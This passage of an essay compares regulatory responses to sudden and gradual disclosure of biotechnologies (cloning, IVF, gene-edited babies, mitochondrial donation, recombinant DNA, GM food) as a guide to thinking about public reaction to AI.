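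Many Americans still want AI to be restrained. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 58% of US adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. After nearly four years of public chatbots, the polling centre AP-NORC titled its October 2026 report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

These polls don't entirely refute the normalisation argument, because they measure what people say when asked. In the weather study, people kept disliking extreme temperatures long after they stopped mentioning them. The public could likewise remain worried about AI but stop writing to legislators about it or voting on it, and officials would feel little pressure to act. A better test would track how often people raise AI unprompted, for example when a pollster asks them to name the country's most important problem, and whether they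 do so less after each new release.

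## Cloning, IVF, gene-edited babies and mitochondrial donation

Polls record only what people want from governments, so we need actual cases to see what governments do after a surprise. Reproductive medicine provides two sudden disclosures and two gradual ones. The public learned almost overnight about Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and about the first gene-edited babies. People argued for years about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, before it produced a baby. Britain also spent years consulting the public before it approved mitochondrial donation, which lets a woman avoid passing on certain inherited diseases. All four technologies involve making or altering embryos in a laboratory, which makes them more comparable than, say, cloning and nuclear power.

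### How the news of Dolly came out

Dolly was born on 5 July 1996 at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. A team led by Ian Wilmut had taken cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and fused them with eggs whose nuclei they had removed, a method called nuclear transfer. Griffin, the institute's assistant director, reports in *Dolly* that 29 of the 277 reconstructed eggs grew well enough to implant in surrogate mothers, and one became a live lamb.

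Roslin kept Dolly's birth secret for seven months because research funding depended on publishing in leading journals, which required silence until the publication date (Roos 2024, *How Dolly the Sheep Sparked Debate Over Cloning*). *Nature* was due to publish the paper on Thursday 27 February 1997, but the *Observer* put the story on its front page the Sunday before. In the first week, Roslin, its commercial partner and its public relations agency answered more than 2,000 telephone calls and let in 16 film crews. Few members of the public wrote to the institute, however, and Griffin thought they were much calmer than the journalists.

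Specialists had more warning than the public. Biologists had cloned frogs by nuclear transfer in the 1950s, and several groups had cloned sheep and cattle from embryo cells by the mid-1980s. Wilmut's team published its own clones from embryo cells in March 1996, which also led to some heated news coverage, according to Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* (1997). Dolly astonished biologists because she showed that an adult cell could restart development, while nearly everyone else was surprised that cloning a person suddenly seemed possible.

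### Clinton's fast but nearly empty ban

The next day, 24 February, President Bill Clinton's *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro* (1997) gave the commission 90 days to review the legal and ethical issues and recommend federal action. On 4 March, nine days after the *Observer* story, Clinton banned federal funding for cloning human beings and asked private scientists to hold off. On 9 June, 106 days after the story, he received the commission's report and sent Congress a bill.

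The March ban changed little because the government already refused to fund most of what the ban covered. The order, *Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), lists the earlier restrictions. In December 1994 Clinton had told the National Institutes of Health (NIH) not to fund the creation of human embryos for research, and Congress had since barred the whole health department from supporting certain embryo research. Those rules did not explicitly cover embryos made for implantation and did not bind every federal agency, and the new order closed both gaps.

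Nobody was known to be using either gap. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research* reported at the time that the NIH was not funding any human cloning. Any attempt to clone a person would probably have come from a private fertility clinic, and those received little or no federal money. The NIH's director, Harold Varmus, thought the order would reassure people and said it "takes the pressure off any need to legislate". If he was right, a quick, weak measure can make a strong one less likely, so faster responses may have less legal force.

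The June bill would have had more effect because it covered private laboratories. The commission had agreed unanimously that trying to create a child by Dolly's method was morally unacceptable, mainly because of the great risks to the child. According to the White House's *President Clinton Announces Cloning Prohibition Act of 1997* (1997), the bill would have banned such attempts for five years and required the commission to report after four and a half years on whether to continue the ban. It did not restrict research on cells or animals. The biotechnology industry had asked for such restraint in March, when BIO, its trade association, backed a pause on cloning people in *Support of Voluntary Moratorium* (1997) but urged Clinton to oppose "hastily drafted laws" that might also stop medical research.

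### What became of the cloning bans

Congress never passed Clinton's bill or any other ban on human cloning, despite further shocks. In January 1998 a Chicago scientist, Richard Seed, announced that he meant to clone a human being, and in December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, claimed without proof that it had done so. Members of Congress introduced new bills both times. The House passed two bans, but both died in the Senate. The Center for Public Integrity counted about 44 cloning bills that Congress had considered by then.

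Almost everyone in the debate opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos, which scientists hoped to use as a source of stem cells. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) reports that President George W. Bush's bioethics council voted unanimously in 2002 against cloning to produce children, but only 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on cloning for medical research. The House passed bills in 2001 and 2003 to ban both kinds of cloning, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, but the Senate acted on neither bill. Marcy Darnovsky, a campaigner for tighter rules on genetic technology, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that the debate "got mired in the abortion controversy". The ban on cloning babies failed because legislators could not separate it from the disputed ban on cloning embryos.

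State legislatures were slow to pass cloning bans. Lawmakers in many states rushed to introduce them after Dolly, but only California passed one that year, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bills to Ban Human Cloning Multiply in States* (2003). Five states had bans by 2002, according to the Guttmacher Institute. The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015) lists seventeen. Seven of those clearly prohibited cloning for research as well, while the other ten allowed it.

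Many other countries passed laws on cloning, but some had done so before Dolly was announced. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed thirty countries, of which 23 had national legislation bearing on human cloning. Sorted by date, those laws are as follows.

| Earliest law listed | Countries |
|---|---|
| Before Dolly (1988–1996) | Spain, Germany, Britain, Sweden, Austria, Iceland |
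| 1997–1999 | Denmark, Mexico, Peru, Switzerland, Finland, Israel |
| 2001–2004 | Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Greece, Italy, South Korea, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Russia |

The table understates how much law existed before Dolly, because some of the later statutes replaced older ones, as in France. It also doesn't show that Dolly caused the other later statutes. The largest group came at least four years after the news, and by then scientists had isolated human stem cells and several doctors were openly promising to clone people.

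Britain rushed through its ban on cloned babies nearly five years after Dolly, in response to a court ruling that existing law did not cover the method used to make her. The 1990 act on fertility treatment and embryo research prohibited replacing the nucleus of an embryo, which Parliament had intended as a ban on cloning, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning*. But the Roslin team had made Dolly by replacing the nucleus of an egg. Soon after the news, the British regulator declared that this method needed a licence and that it would not issue one for treatment. In 2001 the ProLife Alliance, a group opposed to cloning, argued in court that the act did not cover the method. The High Court agreed on 15 November, which left human cloning unregulated, and the government pushed the emergency ban through Parliament within weeks. The Court of Appeal then overturned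 the ruling, as Progress Educational Trust's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law* reports.

International bodies also did less than the alarm suggested they would. The Council of Europe linked its ban on human cloning directly to Dolly the sheep, according to The Irish Times' *Protocol on human cloning*. It opened the protocol for signature on 12 January 1998, less than a year after the news, and 19 countries signed that day. The protocol binds only countries that ratify it, and Britain could not sign because it had not signed the wider convention the protocol belongs to. The United Nations spent four years trying to agree on a treaty and gave up because its members disagreed about research cloning, as the Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) reported. The General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

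### IVF after years of argument

Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported in 1969 that they had fertilised human eggs in a dish. Theologians, doctors and scientists argued about the work throughout the next decade, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund it in 1971. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in July 1978. People had by then spent nine years discussing whether such a child should exist, but her birth still made headlines around the world, so exposure was gradual only by comparison with Dolly.

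The British government waited four more years before it set up an inquiry, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 her committee recommended that a new statutory authority license fertility clinics and embryo research, and that research on any embryo stop 14 days after fertilisation. But in February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have outlawed embryo research, and its opponents stopped it only by using up the available time. Scientists and doctors then set up a voluntary licensing body and campaigned for their research. In April 1990 MPs backed embryo research by 364 votes to 193.

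The resulting Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act allowed embryo research under licence and made it a crime to create an embryo outside the body without one. Germany's Embryo Protection Act, passed in the same year, outlawed embryo research, including the creation of embryos for it, and banned cloning for any purpose. Germans had learned about IVF as gradually as the British and had known about it for as long. Germans' memory of Nazi medicine probably explains more of the difference between the two laws than the pace of exposure does.

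The American response was slower. Federal regulations barred the government from funding research on human IVF until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. In May 1979 the board reported that such research was ethically acceptable and could receive federal money. The health department never adopted the advice, dissolved the board in 1980 and did not appoint another, so no project could get the required review. This accidental freeze on funding lasted until Congress abolished the requirement in 1993. In 1996 Congress attached a ban on funding most embryo research to the annual budget, and has renewed it ever since. Private clinics kept treating patients throughout.

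American rules on embryos have often responded more to abortion politics than to scientific news. Andrews notes in *Legislators as Lobbyists* that 24 states banned research on human embryos and fetuses after the Supreme Court established a right to abortion in 1973, five years before the first IVF birth.

Here is how cloning and IVF score on the four measures of harshness in the two countries.

| | Speed | Legal force | Breadth | Duration |
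|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, US | One day to the first official act | Funding condition; criminal or civil bans in some states | Federal money; private work only in those states | No end date on the funding ban |
| Cloning, Britain | Soon after the news | Existing licensing law; criminal ban in 2001 | Cloned babies; research allowed under licence | Still banned, now under the amended 1990 act |
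| IVF, US | Within ten months of the birth | Funding condition | Federally funded research; clinics exempt | 1980–1993, then a related budget ban |
| IVF, Britain | Four years to an inquiry | Criminal law enforcing licences | All clinics and laboratories | Still in force |

How suddenly a technology was disclosed closely matches the speed column, but not the other columns. In the United States, cloning, which was disclosed suddenly, and IVF, which became known gradually, both ended up with a federal funding ban. Britain regulated IVF under a criminal law, while the United States never had a comparable national law on cloning. The main exception is that many governments banned the creation of cloned babies but allowed IVF.

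### What else set cloning apart from IVF

The cloning method used to make Dolly allows a cleaner test than the comparison with IVF, because it has two possible human uses. A doctor could implant the cloned embryo to produce a baby, or a scientist could take stem cells from it. Dolly raised both possibilities at once, so sudden disclosure can't explain any difference between the rules for them. Pattinson and Caulfield found that none of the thirty countries permitted cloning to produce a baby, but up to thirteen might allow it for research, and Belgium and Britain had deliberately legislated to permit research cloning. The two uses differ in their purpose and in whether a child bears the risk.

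The shock may have pushed only the more disliked use past the point where legislators act, as in the threshold model for dreaded technologies. If so, surprise mattered but was not enough on its own to produce a ban.

Cloning also offered less medical benefit than IVF. In 1978 infertile couples wanted IVF, and a healthy baby showed that it could work. Hardly anyone needed a cloned child in 1997, and the evidence suggested that cloning was unsafe. Some of Roslin's lambs had died late in pregnancy or soon after birth with developmental abnormalities, and Griffin himself thought that trying the method in women would be "grossly unethical". Critics of both technologies objected to making babies in laboratories, but cloning raised the further objection that it would copy the genes of an existing person.

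Consent explains less, since no child agrees to how it is conceived. Concealment also seems to have mattered little. Roslin kept Dolly's birth secret for seven months, but it was following a well-known publishing custom and put nobody in danger. Clinton's letter and funding order discussed the ethics of human cloning but did not mention the delay.

In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought test-tube babies were against God's will. In 1978, Gallup found about 60% in favour of IVF. People may have become used to the idea, but Gallup polled them just after the birth of a healthy girl conceived by IVF, so they may have been responding to good evidence instead. Growing familiarity also did not end the American restrictions on funding.

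The pair supports the view that the technology and its politics determine how harsh regulation is, fairly strongly so for legal force and breadth. Dolly was a focusing event that put cloning on governments' agendas, and some of the laws of 1997 and 1998 would probably have come later without her. But six countries had passed relevant laws without any such shock, and the United States, where the president responded to the news within a day, still had no federal ban eighteen years later.

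### He Jiankui's announcement

On 25 November 2018 journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had been trying to produce gene-edited babies, and he then announced that twin girls had already been born. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter the girls' CCR5 gene when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Because the change was in every cell, the twins could pass it on to their children. Researchers call this heritable genome editing, a term that excludes editing embryos that nobody implants and editing a patient's non-reproductive cells.

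Chinese health authorities ordered an investigation the next day. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison, but it had to convict him of practising medicine without a licence. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) explain in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that this was because ethical guidelines from 2003 already prohibited what he had done but set no penalty.

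China then put the prohibition into law. It added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code in May 2020, and in December 2020 it created a crime of illegally implanting edited or cloned human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. In July 2024 an official ethics guideline repeated that clinical research on heritable editing was "irresponsible" and not allowed, but described conditions under which the government might one day consider it. The State Council of China's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), in force since May 2026, counts implanting an altered embryo as clinical research and forbids any clinical research that the state has expressly prohibited or that involves significant ethical issues.

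China responded within a day and moved from a guideline to a criminal offence in 25 months, and the offence is still in force. The scope of the rules changed much less, because heritable editing was already off limits and China still permits laboratory research on embryos. This is the best evidence in either pair that a shock can harden the law. There was a smaller shock in 2015, when Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou published the first experiment in editing human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Foreign scientists objected loudly, but China did not make heritable editing a crime. Zou and colleagues counted fewer than ten Chinese articles on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing in 2015, and 205 on the ethics or regulation of the subject in 2019.

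However, the births rather than the surprise may have prompted the new law. If He had given public progress reports for three years and then produced the same children, China would still have had gene-edited babies and a guideline it could not enforce.

### Calls for a moratorium

Outside China, the announcement led to much condemnation but very little new binding law. The news broke just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, where the organising committee called such births too risky for the time being but said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. In *Nature* in 2019, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other scientists called for a moratorium on heritable editing. That March, an advisory committee to the World Health Organization (WHO) said it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed. *The Ethics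 of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* notes that the WHO committee did not recommend a moratorium.

One reason for the lack of new law is that much of the world already had policies against heritable editing. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine explicitly prohibits inheritable genetic modification, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*. A 2020 survey of policies in 96 countries, cited by Zou and colleagues, found 70 with clear policies against heritable editing and none that allowed it. A sudden disclosure can't add much to an existing prohibition unless, as in China, nobody can enforce it.

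Some expert bodies became more open to heritable editing. In 2020 an international commission convened by American and British scientific academies recommended how a country might supervise a first clinical use. The following year the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". But in May 2025 two professional societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry alliance called for a ten-year moratorium.

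By 2026 researchers were taking smaller steps in public. In June, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described new experiments on human embryos at the single-cell stage. In September, Origin Genomics, a New York startup, argued that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos could outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* described global oversight as still fragmented and largely voluntary.

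Steps like these worry people who think gradual exposure makes societies too accepting. They may also reflect better techniques and a stronger medical case. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients treated with gene editing can still pass the faulty gene to their children.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, or from the newly fertilised egg, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child gets nearly all of its genes from its parents and a tiny fraction from the donor. The method resembles the one that produced Dolly, which also moved a nucleus from one cell to another.

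British law banned mitochondrial donation at first. When Parliament amended the 1990 act in 2008, it let ministers lift the ban by regulation, with Parliament's approval. Between 2011 and 2014 an expert panel reviewed the science three times and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics examined the ethics. In the same period the fertility regulator surveyed the public and held open meetings, and the government published draft regulations for comment. Most people who wrote in about the draft opposed it. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

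The four measures of harshness give an unusual result here because the official response made the law less restrictive. The vote came more than six years after the act was amended. The regulations replaced a criminal prohibition with a licensing system, limited treatment to serious mitochondrial disease and required the regulator to approve each patient. They came into force in October 2015 and still apply. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born after the treatment.

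### Did Britain's consultation help elsewhere?

It did not help in the United States. In December 2015, ten months after the British votes, Congress added a rider to the annual budget that prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify an embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. Such trials need the FDA's permission, so the rider effectively bans trials of both mitochondrial donation and the kind of editing that He later carried out. In early 2016 a panel of the US National Academies, which the FDA had asked for advice, concluded that careful trials of mitochondrial donation could be ethical, but its advice had no effect, as with the approval of IVF research in 1979.

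*Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* mentions the rider among American measures after the He affair, but Congress had first passed it almost three years before his announcement. His experiment may have helped to preserve it. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft budget, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Surprise may also have contributed to the rider's original passage, because Huang's embryo experiment had made news a few months earlier. If so, surprise at gene editing in China helped to block a different technology, mitochondrial donation, which Britain had discussed for years.

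Australia, by contrast, legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022, after a public consultation and a Senate inquiry that studied the British experience. Britain's work gave Australian legislators a tested model, but they still had to persuade their own public. American politicians had the same model but no similar process that could turn it into law, because the debate over embryos was already part of the debate over abortion.

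Mitochondrial donation also had a sudden disclosure, in September 2016, when news broke that John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, had used it to produce a baby boy. He had transferred the embryo in Mexico to avoid American restrictions. The FDA sent Zhang a warning letter in August 2017, and Congress passed no new ban. This looks mild compared with China's response to He, but American officials had less need of a new law because the rider was already in place.

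### How much the second pair can show

He's experiment and the British programme differed in nearly every way that might affect regulation.

| | Gene-edited babies in China | Mitochondrial donation in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Altered a nuclear gene in every cell | Left nuclear genes unaltered but added a donor's mitochondrial genes |
| Earlier law | A guideline without penalties | A statutory ban that ministers could lift |
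| Consent | Forms presented the project as AIDS vaccine research | Patients apply for a procedure that the regulator approves case by case |
| Medical benefit | Small, since clinics could already prevent infection from the father | Avoids serious disease while allowing a genetically related child |
| Concealment | Secret work; investigators said he had forged an ethics review | Public reviews before any patient was treated |

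Every row of the table favours a milder response in Britain, so comparing the two cases can't isolate the effect of surprise. The comparison weakly supports the view that the technology and trust in its makers matter more than the pace of disclosure. He Jiankui went to prison for what he did to his patients and the rules he broke, and a slower announcement would not have excused either.

Nevertheless, openness could have prevented the experiment. If He had applied for permission in 2016 and published his plans, officials could have refused, and no edited babies would have been born. The British public and Parliament could likewise have rejected mitochondrial donation at several points before any woman received treatment. Gradual exposure may therefore differ from sudden disclosure partly because people can still say no. A developer that reveals its work in stages but has already decided to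 finish it does not give them that choice.

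## Recombinant DNA, modified food, H5N1 and the synthetic cell

In 1974 a group of American biologists publicly warned about the risks of recombinant DNA research, which involves joining DNA from different organisms and growing the result in a living cell. They spoke early enough for other people to object, which He Jiankui failed to do 44 years later. Four later cases outside human reproduction became known in other ways. Companies put genetically modified crops into food without most shoppers noticing. The news that scientists had altered the H5N1 flu virus came as a shock. The makers of a cell with a synthetic genome briefed officials before they announced it. In 2024 scientists warned about "mirror" bacteria that nobody yet knew how to build.

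### A pause that scientists imposed on themselves

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the alarm to a telephone call in June 1971, when the microbiologist Robert Pollack rang Paul Berg of Stanford University to object to an experiment Berg was planning. Berg wanted to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with genes that could grow in *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Pollack reportedly told his students that nobody should do the messiest experiments in secret and then reveal them at a press conference. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

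By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to splice DNA from different sources, and biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Berg chaired the resulting committee, which on 18 July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The committee had no legal power, and no experiment had harmed anyone.

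The NIH set up an advisory committee 81 days later. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that most research could restart with safeguards, but that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to start the pause.

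Fear of outside control helped produce this agreement. On the last evening, a law professor explained how scientists might be liable for injuries and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. According to Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH that year, the scientists were then more determined to show they could finish what they had started.

Sixteen journalists had attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended, so their stories came out together. Fredrickson describes the coverage as mostly respectful, but Time's *Doomsday* reports that newspapers that had paid little attention until then "erupted with scare headlines". Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months later. Even an early warning can surprise the public. Specialists had been discussing the danger for nearly four years, but many readers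 must have learned about the technology and its possible dangers on the same day.

In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that ranked experiments by possible hazard and set a containment level for each rank, from P1, for organisms considered harmless, to P4, which required airlocks and protective clothing. Scientists could also reduce the risk by using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that the rules at first covered only NIH-supported research. Other federal agencies then applied them to their own grants, and most companies complied voluntarily.

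### Cambridge finds out from a newspaper

The best-known local backlash came in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard had not told residents clearly what it was planning. In February 1976 the university placed a classified advertisement in a local paper for a public meeting about plans to "renovate" laboratory space. The advertisement did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned about the laboratory from a newspaper cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", on 8 June. He held a hearing 15 days later, on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines. That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months.

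The same technology met a harsher response where people felt that someone had tried to slip it past them, which looks like a small case of quiet introduction, but the distrust predated the laboratory. Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem. His supporters in industrial East Cambridge had long resented having no say over what employers built near their homes, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

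The moratorium gave a citizens' board time to study the question. Its members included clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor, and it met twice a week through the autumn, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra local requirements, such as a biohazards committee and regular inspections. The council agreed in February, replacing a seven-month ban with milder rules that lasted.

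Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area that had their own rules by 2024. Biotechnology companies came to prefer places with rules, because they could predict what a city would allow before they borrowed money to build there. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen, one of these companies, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Slovic later thought this kind of accident could turn people against DNA technology, but Biogen's president only had to test sewer water and answer questions from the city. The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

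### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. One proposal would have halted the research pending a risk assessment. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile 1977 article in Reason, described Kennedy's bill as creating a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

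Scientists campaigned hard against Kennedy's bill. In June 1977, 137 people at a conference of molecular biologists signed a letter opposing it. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credits the campaign with persuading Kennedy to withdraw his support that autumn, but also accuses the researchers of silencing colleagues. Ursula Goodenough, a Harvard biologist without a senior post, said she had dropped out of the argument because she felt pressured.

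Some of the lobbying, however, was for a law. Harvard wanted a federal statute that would override local rules like those in Cambridge. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* (1978) that Harvard and two other universities had formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Harvard stopped supporting a House bill when an amendment weakened its override clause. Kennedy wanted cities to keep the right to set stricter rules than the federal government. As with cloning, many of those involved wanted a law but could not agree on one, in this case because they disagreed about whether federal or local rules should prevail.

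### Did experience or lobbying loosen the rules?

The NIH began to ease its guidelines at the end of 1978. In 1980 it twice lowered the containment requirements, first for many experiments on K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12. By 1982, six years after the first guidelines, little of the original system remained except local oversight and prior review of certain experiments.

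There is good evidence that scientists had learned something. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Sullivan reported that year in *Legislative the Laboratories* that new findings had convinced several of the people who first raised the alarm. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama changed his mind. In 1974 he had sent colleagues a 16-page letter calling for tighter restrictions than Berg's committee wanted, and promised to stop some of his own experiments. In April 1977 he sent the NIH evidence for relaxing the rules. His reversal is more informative than the views of people who had opposed restrictions from the start.

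Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues instead that governments, companies and scientists settled the dispute by pressing their interests, without resolving the technical problems. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, told Chira that the NIH was weakening its guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever", and suspected that it wanted to finish before Congress passed a law. An NIH spokesman denied this, saying the proposals were older than the bills. But the dates partly support King, because the NIH published its plan for a risk-assessment programme in April 1979, more than three months after the looser rules took effect.

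A clean record rules out frequent accidents but not rare ones. If each experiment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, 3,000 experiments in a row would still be harmless about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That is reassuring if the possible harm is a spoiled culture, but not if it is an epidemic. The case for relaxing the rules therefore also depended on biological arguments about why K-12 could not survive and spread.

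Lobbying probably did more than the evidence to stop a statute, but the evidence better explains which rules the committee relaxed first. It relaxed the rules for E. coli K-12 before those for less well-studied organisms. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The vote suggests that the committee was not simply doing what leading scientists wanted.

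Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, which fits both explanations, because the evidence and the fear of losing a new industry both spread between countries. In Britain, where trade unions representing laboratory workers had seats on the advisory group, policy differed from the American approach until about 1978 and then moved towards it.

The restrictions themselves seem to have done little harm. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir that they delayed research by two or three years at most.

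### Modified food on two continents

Genetically modified food is the best test of quiet introduction, because the same crops reached Americans and Europeans at nearly the same time. In 1996 American farmers began growing soybeans that Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller. Merchants mixed them with ordinary soybeans, and the first shipments reached Europe that autumn, after the EU had approved the import. A large share of processed food contained soya, so shoppers on both continents began eating the new beans in products that weren't labelled as genetically modified.

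In March 1996, about eight months before the soybeans arrived, the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in young people. It had insisted for years that beef was safe. Hochman and colleagues count this crisis among the influences on European attitudes, along with low confidence in food regulators, heavy press coverage and well-connected campaign groups. Regulators who have been wrong about beef may not persuade many people that soya is safe, even if they are right.

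Austria banned a modified maize in February 1997. The EU required labels on food containing modified soya or maize in 1998, and approved no new modified crops after that October. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing ingredients to their source. This moratorium needed no new law, since a large enough group of governments could stop an approval by refusing to vote for it. It ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of modified sweetcorn.

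The permanent rules were broader than the moratorium. A 2001 directive limited approvals to ten years and required monitoring after sale. Two 2003 regulations made companies trace modified ingredients through the supply chain and label them, even in products such as oil that no longer contained modified DNA. They exempted accidental traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient. In 2015 the EU also gave national governments more freedom to ban the growing of approved crops, and most of them did so in all or part of their territory.

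American regulators had chosen a milder approach before the crops went on sale. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat modified food like other food unless the modification changed the food in some important way. It asked companies to consult it but did not require them to. In surveys during the 2000s, only about a quarter of Americans thought they had ever eaten modified food, although nearly all of them must have.

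The United States did have one sudden discovery, in September 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a modified maize, in taco shells. The EPA had approved it only for animal feed, because it might cause allergies. Companies recalled hundreds of products and the EPA stopped approving crops for animals alone, but Congress passed no law in response. It did not act until 2016, when it required companies to disclose modified ingredients but let them do so through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The same law cancelled state labelling laws, including the one in Vermont that seems to have made people there less hostile to modified food.

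Quiet introduction was therefore not enough to cause harsh rules. The United States and Europe also differed in trust in regulators, in who could block approvals, and in who profited, since American farmers grew and exported the crops that Europeans were importing. The StarLink discovery was also smaller, because it involved one variety in the wrong place, whereas Europeans discovered that a whole technology was already in their food.

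Still, European governments' demands suggest that concealment made matters worse. Five governments made labelling and tracing the condition for lifting the moratorium. These measures prevent people from eating a crop unknowingly but don't make it safer to eat. Safety worries can also lead people to want labels, so this is not proof, but a public concerned only with toxicity would have had more reason to demand better tests.

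Selling modified food openly did little to protect it once the controversy had started. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée. It sold well for more than two years. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a scientist in Aberdeen, said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats, and the following year the supermarkets withdrew the purée along with other modified products.

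### Europe's exception for gene-edited plants

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that loosens its rules for some plants made with new genomic techniques, such as CRISPR. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, explain that it divides these plants into two categories. A plant goes into category 1 if its changes are few and simple enough that conventional breeding could have produced them. Once officials have verified this, the law treats it like a conventional plant. All others go into category 2 and stay under the existing rules for genetically modified organisms. The EU still has no easier path for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

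According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable*, Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides be kept out of category 1. The soybeans and maize that caused controversy in the 1990s had these traits. Thirty years later, those crops still have no exemption, which counts against the idea that people eventually accept what becomes familiar.

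The new plants also promise different benefits from the first modified crops, which mainly helped farmers. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) highlights resistance to climate stress and lower pesticide use, and low-gluten wheat is in development. This fits Gaskell's finding that usefulness is a precondition for support.

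Critics object to how little shoppers will be told. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The compromise negotiators reached in December 2025 required a label on category 1 seed but not on the food made from it. The rules start to apply two years after they enter into force, and Europeans may then eat edited plants without knowing it, as they once did with modified soya. This time the public had years of warning and an open vote, so a later scandal would show whether public debate over the rules makes up for the lack of labels on food.

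### H5N1 and the rules for risky virus research

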